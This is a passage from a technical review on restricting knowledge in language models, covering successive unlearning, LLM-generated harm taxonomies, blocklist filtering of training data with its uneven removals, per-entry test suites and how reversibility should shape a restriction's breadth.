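### Removing topics one after another

Successive unlearning is closer to restriction than fact editing is, and it degrades models after far fewer steps. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed five groups of four invented authors from a small model. The table gives a combined score for the abilities and knowledge the model should keep. This score was 0.52 before unlearning. The first two methods also trained on a retain set.

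| Method | After 1 group | After 5 groups |
|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| task vectors | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| ALKN | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The researchers distinguish two causes of the degradation. Each removal does some damage, which accumulates. Each removal also makes the model partly forget similar topics later on the list, so removing those topics at full strength changes the model more than necessary. The researchers also removed each group from a fresh copy of the model until it had forgotten roughly as much as it did when the groups were removed in succession. This did less damage than the successive removals.

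ALKN, their own method, addresses both causes. Like the task-vector method, it trains a temporary copy to know the target better, then subtracts the resulting change from the model. It aims for a smaller change when the model has already partly forgotten the target, and it favours changing weights that earlier removals left alone. Removing strongly related material remained difficult. After ALKN removed three Harry Potter books in turn, the model's score for completing general text fell from 0.76 to 0.56, compared with a fall to zero with NPO.

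Xu and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent caused a rapid decline within 25 removal requests. Their method, FIT, preserved strong general abilities in a test with up to 300 requests. FIT first discards passages that repeat earlier requests, because overlapping removals repeatedly suppress the same common words. But similar passages are not always repeats. "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look alike but identify different people, so FIT keeps a similar passage if leaving it out would noticeably change the model's prediction error on the request.

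An unlearning method can work well on the first request and fail on later ones. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a test with four successive removals of news articles. Between the first removal and the fourth, a model edited with SimNPO, an unlearning method, lost 37% of the knowledge it should have kept. Adding a training term to separate the material to forget from the rest cut this loss to 3%, but forgetting weakened over the successive removals. With a weaker version of the term, the results were almost the same as plain SimNPO's on the first request but collapsed by the third.

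Peleg and colleagues got more encouraging results when they removed SUITE's four topics from a Llama model one after another. With JensUn++, the first three topics stayed completely forgotten after the fourth removal, while 12% of the facts about the fourth remained. Removing all four together preserved slightly more of the model's other knowledge but also left slightly more of the targeted knowledge. But four unrelated topics are an easier case than a list of similar entries.

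As Diamant and colleagues found with other methods, the damage to related knowledge hardly showed on a general exam. After GradDiff removed the four topics, the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.0% to 57.2%, but its accuracy on the subjects closest to those topics fell from 44.0% to 17.3%.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports that a retain set alone doesn't stop this erosion as requests accumulate, and describes a method that keeps new updates from disturbing earlier removals. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, mentions that a developer can instead repeat the removal for the whole forget set with each new request, as is possible with image models.

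### What to monitor as a list is applied

A developer should test the model after every batch of entries and compare it with the original model. Comparing it only with the previous version can hide a slow decline.

| Quantity | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| scores on a general exam, perplexity and the quality of free writing | collapse that tests of the entries miss |
| accuracy on each entry's closest neighbours | local damage that a general exam averages away |
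| forgetting of all earlier entries | removed knowledge that has returned |
| knowledge of entries still waiting | topics the model has partly forgotten, which need a gentler edit |
| use of conflicting documents | worse judgement on questions unrelated to the list |
| size of the weights in each edited layer, and their distance from the original | accumulating change |
| rotation of the dominant directions | damage to the structure that supports general abilities |

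The last two measures can help explain a problem, but they can't replace tests of behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' most stable runs, the weights of one layer still grew by about a quarter between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, yet the model lost little general ability.

The order of the entries also needs testing. *ICCU* (2026), which describes a way to handle deletion requests in periodic rounds, lists independence from order among the requirements for successive unlearning. Anand made the same 1,000 edits to Mistral in three orders, and the damage to the model's judgement of documents varied more than threefold. Before choosing a batch size, a developer can apply a sample of the list in several orders. The developer can also save a copy of the weights before each batch in case a later test fails.

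## How can a long list be written, tested and revised automatically?

Writing a long list by hand is slow. One research team spent 328 hours sorting 687 faulty pieces of code into two sets of categories. Language models can now do much of this work. A program collects candidate concepts from policies, incident reports and other text, then groups similar ones. A language model names and defines each group, merges near-duplicates, and writes examples of what each entry should and shouldn't cover. The developer tests the list, releases it and revises it as errors appear. Researchers have mostly built and measured these steps separately, and often for purposes other than restricting AI models.

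### Collecting and grouping candidates

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, built a list of AI harms from 575,000 Reddit posts. A language model extracted 1.6 million short phrases, such as "API token leaks", from summaries of the posts. It then merged the phrases in batches of 200 until about 43,000 remained. The researchers ranked these by the number of posts each came from and had the model arrange the top 20,000 into a hierarchy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Each subcategory's definition covers the causes of the harm, its effects and the limits of the category, much like a scope note.

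Ranking by frequency removes rare harms. When the researchers compared their list with an expert one, it fully covered 13 of the 24 expert categories, partly covered eight and missed three. Their list includes cyberattacks but not weapons development, because too few posts discussed it. A restriction list shouldn't leave out a harm this severe, so a developer should also take candidates from laws and company policies, and exempt severe harms from any frequency cut-off.

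The hierarchy is also suspiciously regular. The instructions allowed two to eight subcategories per category, yet 11 of the 12 categories have exactly four and the other has three. This probably reflects the model's tendency to write symmetrical lists more than the content of the posts. The regularity hides differences in breadth, since "General User Frustration and Abandonment" is on the same level as grief over a discontinued AI companion. The broader category for user frustration applied to 45% of all posts.

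*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of grouping texts, using software problems that experts had already categorised. CLIMB turns each text into a numerical representation, clusters similar ones and has a language model name the clusters. TnT-LLM has the model summarise the texts and revise a draft list batch by batch. CLIMB was 8 to 49 times cheaper, but its lists scored about one point lower than the experts' on a five-point quality scale, particularly for keeping categories distinct. TnT-LLM's lists scored about the same as the experts'.

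CLIMB did well when the wording of a text revealed its category, and worse when the category had to be inferred, as when logs of failures were grouped by cause. Many restricted concepts also have to be inferred. For example, requests to attack a computer system and requests to defend it use much the same words, so clustering by similarity may put them together.

### Names, definitions and duplicates

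Language models also create unnecessary categories. Nakashima and colleagues told both methods how many categories to produce, but for the largest expert list, with 69 narrow categories, TnT-LLM produced 3.3 times as many as the experts on average. When three language models then sorted the original texts using the generated lists, they never used about a fifth of the narrowest categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement fell from 0.47 at the top level to 0.37 at the bottom. It fell by a similar amount for the experts' list, from 0.53 to 0.43, so narrow categories are hard to apply whether models or experts write them.

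*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) describes a system with more checks. Six or seven copies of a language model each draft a list of categories from a sample of the texts, some with instructions to split finely and others to merge when in doubt. Another copy combines the drafts, reading some of the texts before it merges two categories. It marks a category as less certain if only one draft contained it. Each definition must describe the concept in general, without citing particular texts or figures.

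An auditing step then tries to place new texts in the categories. Normally the list is finished only when more than 85% of these texts fit somewhere, every category has at least five of them, and the model's confidence in the matches is high. On seven collections with known categories, including bank customers' questions, the system beat the best earlier method by 47% on a standard measure of agreement. For a restriction list, invented examples should count towards the five-text minimum, and someone should read the texts that fit nowhere, because they may include the most dangerous ones.

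Merging duplicates by name is risky because people can use the same name for different concepts. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes grouping risk categories from many safety datasets by the similarity of their labels. But in *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024), two experts each wrote a concept called "bullying". One defined it as hateful content aimed at a person, and the other as anything that affects the user's mental health. A program should therefore compare definitions and examples as well as names.

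*FoodTaxo* (2025) reports that language models don't yet place broader concepts reliably, so a person needs to check these placements too, as with Tu and colleagues' automatic groupings.

### Letting policy writers redraw the boundaries

Lam and colleagues built AI Policy Projector at Apple to help people write and revise such concepts. The tool takes cases, each made up of a request and a model's answer, and plots them on a map with similar cases close together. A policy writer can select a group of cases, name and define the concept they share, and see which other cases a language model classifies as matching the definition. The writer then combines concepts into rules. For example, one rule requires the model to suppress an endorsement and add a source if an answer contains both medical advice and an endorsement.

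In the paper's worked example, an imaginary policy writer defines "disputed territories", finds that the matches include historical conflicts, and narrows the definition to ongoing ones. Seeing the matches right away makes this kind of mistake easier to catch before release.

Twelve safety experts at Apple tried the tool on 400 summaries of emails and text messages. They wrote 24 rules, using 12 concepts from an existing list and 31 of their own. Several rules were exceptions. For example, one expert wanted the model to summarise violent threats with a warning instead of blocking them, because the recipient might need to know about them. Most experts found the tool helpful, but the study didn't test whether it helped them write better rules.

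The tool can also suggest missing concepts. To test this, the researchers hid eight of 18 categories in a labelled dataset. One run recovered 40% of the hidden categories on average, and three runs together recovered 72.5%. If each run had found categories independently, three would have recovered about 78% (1 − 0.6³), but the runs kept missing some of the same categories, including adult content and conspiracy theories. The researchers suggest this happened because the instructions asked for harms and the model treated these categories as less overtly harmful than violence. A developer who relies on one model and one set of instructions will repeat such omissions throughout the list.

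The tool's classifier found 99.2% of the cases that belonged to a concept, but only 67.2% of the cases it flagged for a concept belonged to it. This error rate is acceptable when a person reviews the matches. If the classifier blocked requests automatically, about a third of the blocks in a similar set of cases would be wrong.

### What term lists remove by mistake

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of web text for training language models. Its creators deleted every page that contained even one word from a list of "bad" words, without reviewing the matches. The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

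*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what the list removed. It removed 7.6% of the documents, reducing the collection from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the words and punctuation marks. The deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest, probably because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

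The deletions also fell unevenly on different groups of people.

| Variety of English | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| other | 7.2% |

A program trained on tweets assigned these varieties, so the figures are estimates, but the differences are very large. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be deleted. The researchers read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian" and judged 36% of those with "gay" and 22% of those with "lesbian" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. They warn that models trained on such data will work poorly for the people whose writing was removed, and recommend against using blocklists to filter web text.

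O'Brien and colleagues used a more careful list for their biology filter. They required two terms to flag a document, and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers were in papers on the restricted topics. In the last phase of training, the term list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Having a classifier review the flagged documents reduced this to 4.96%, and raising the classifier's threshold reduced it to 2.02%.

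The classifier weakened the restriction only slightly. The table compares models trained with each filter in both phases, using the 4.96% version of the classifier.

| Filter | Accuracy on hazardous biology | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| term list | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| term list, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

Even with the classifier, the filter deleted an article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices and a question about protecting software from copying. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened in the real training data, but they think the false positive rate was probably high.

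A classifier's severity scores can be just as misleading. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated "severe". Only 2.7% were severe, and 61% were harmless, including safety data sheets and source code. The developers accepted these errors because they were only adding a written reflection to each flagged document. The same labels would be a poor basis for deleting documents.

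Some developers still filter only broad categories. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data before training, and says that filters for individual harms will come later.

### A test suite for one entry

Each entry needs tests on both sides of its boundary. The table gives examples for an entry on phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other private information).

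| Type of test | Request | Should this entry flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| paraphrase | Write an email that looks like it's from a bank and gets people to enter their passwords. | yes |
| narrower concept | Write a phone script for getting an employee's login code by posing as technical support. | yes |
| sibling | Write a letter about a fake lottery prize that asks for a fee. | no, but an entry on advance-fee fraud should |
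| parent | What are the most common kinds of fraud? | no |
| shared word | Which albums did the band Phish release? | no |
| harmless use | How can I teach my staff to recognise phishing emails? | no |

A language model can write hundreds of requests of each type from the entry's definition, narrower concepts and exclusions. The requests should vary in form as well as wording. O'Brien and colleagues' labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They kept all versions of a paper together, in either the training data or the test data, so that the classifier couldn't pass the test by recognising a paper it had already seen.

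If a model writes both the definition and the tests, the tests may repeat the model's mistakes. Some tests should therefore come from real requests, labeled by people or a different model. Similarly, *No Safe Dose* (2026) points out that an image collection with "0%" unsafe pictures is clean only according to the classifier that filtered it.

The number of tests limits what a perfect score can prove. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a classifier that passes 30 tests could still have an error rate of almost 10%. With 300 tests, the limit is about 1%. Testing each entry in a list of 200 with 300 harmless requests would take 60,000 requests, which is practical only if a program generates and scores most of them.

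Tests of an edited model also need to show what knowledge remains, which Peleg and colleagues' questions do by covering topics at graded distances from the target.

### Testing the whole list after a change

After changing one entry, a developer should rerun the tests for every entry. A new exception to "phishing" may conflict with "impersonation", and a longer policy can make a classifier worse at applying rules that haven't changed.

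Developers should also run the old and new lists on the same large sample of ordinary requests. Matching totals can hide changes in which requests are flagged. If each version flags 500 of 100,000 requests but only 400 are flagged by both, the new list blocks 100 requests that used to get through and allows 100 that used to be blocked. Someone should read examples from both groups.

Developers can also sample from everything the list removes, since the mistake in C4 was visible only in the deleted documents. They can then compare the rates of wrongful flags for different dialects, languages and subjects. If 2% of users write in a dialect whose harmless requests are flagged 42% of the time, they add only 0.84 percentage points to the overall rate, so a developer who looks only at that rate could overlook them.

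### When to split, merge or retire an entry

Löwe and Silcock's system can merge, split, rename, add or remove categories, or leave them unchanged. When it rejects a change, it records the idea so that it doesn't investigate the same question again. Changes to the structure trigger a new audit with texts the system hasn't used before.

A restriction list needs similar decisions, but with its own reasons for them:

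- **Split** an entry if parts of it need different actions, or if one part causes most of the wrongful blocks.
- **Merge** entries if reviewers often confuse them and they trigger the same action.
- **Retire** an entry if the reason for it no longer applies, for example because the information has become easy to find elsewhere. A lack of recent violations isn't enough, because the entry may be what deters them.

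An entry's identifier should keep the same meaning over time. If a developer splits "fraud" into "phishing" and "investment scams", both should get new identifiers, and the old one should stay in the records with a note of what replaced it. To compare results with earlier years, a program can count the requests that either new entry flags, counting a request only once if both flag it. If the new entries together cover more or less than the old one did, the developer also has to run the old and new versions on the same stored requests for a while.

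The record should include the version of the whole list, the classifier, its threshold and the instructions given to any language model, because changing any of these can change the results. It should also include dates. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes filtering web pages with a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses that its maintainer updated two or three times a week. Two collections filtered with this list a month apart would have used different versions.

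### How reversibility should affect breadth

A filter is the easiest restriction to undo. The developer can restore the previous version of a filter entry for all users at once, without changing the model. To undo an edit to the weights, the developer has to reapply the other edits to the original model, retest the result and replace every copy in use.

Undoing a choice of training data can mean retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues' fairly small models each took about five days to train on 128 high-end processors. Rathi and Radford argue that a developer can train the missing material back in at a reasonable cost, but how much training this takes is unclear. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's prediction error, but O'Brien and colleagues' models still resisted relearning after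 300 million tokens. The studies used different subjects and measures, and a model may learn to predict the style of medical text before it learns the facts.

Developers can also plan exceptions for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving these users access to a database of the removed material, since filtered models can still use information in a prompt. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that concentrates restricted knowledge in chosen weights, which the developer can then remove. The developer could in principle keep a complete copy of the model for approved users. The method also tolerates some labelling errors.

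Mistakes last longer when a restriction is harder to undo. If a faulty entry in a filter blocks 1,000 harmless requests a day and the developer corrects it after a week, it will have blocked 7,000. If the same mistake is in the training data and the next model arrives after 180 days, it will have blocked 180,000, or about 26 times as many. In the earlier example, where a miss was 999 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold for restricting something was 0.1%. Multiplying the harm of a wrongful block by 26 raises the threshold to 26 / (26 + 999), or about 2.5%. The entry for the training data should therefore be narrower than the one for the filter.

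This reasoning assumes that the developer can still correct a miss by adding a filter. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies, so both kinds of mistake become permanent. A broad data filter may then be justified if a miss could be catastrophic. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much data rather than too little.

For a model that stays on the developer's own servers, a new entry can start as a filter that records matches without blocking anything. The developer can then turn on blocking, broadly if the risk is urgent, and narrow the entry after finding wrongful blocks, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its biology rules. Part of a concept is a good candidate for removal from the weights or the next model's training data only if it has remained stable through several revisions and has few harmless uses.
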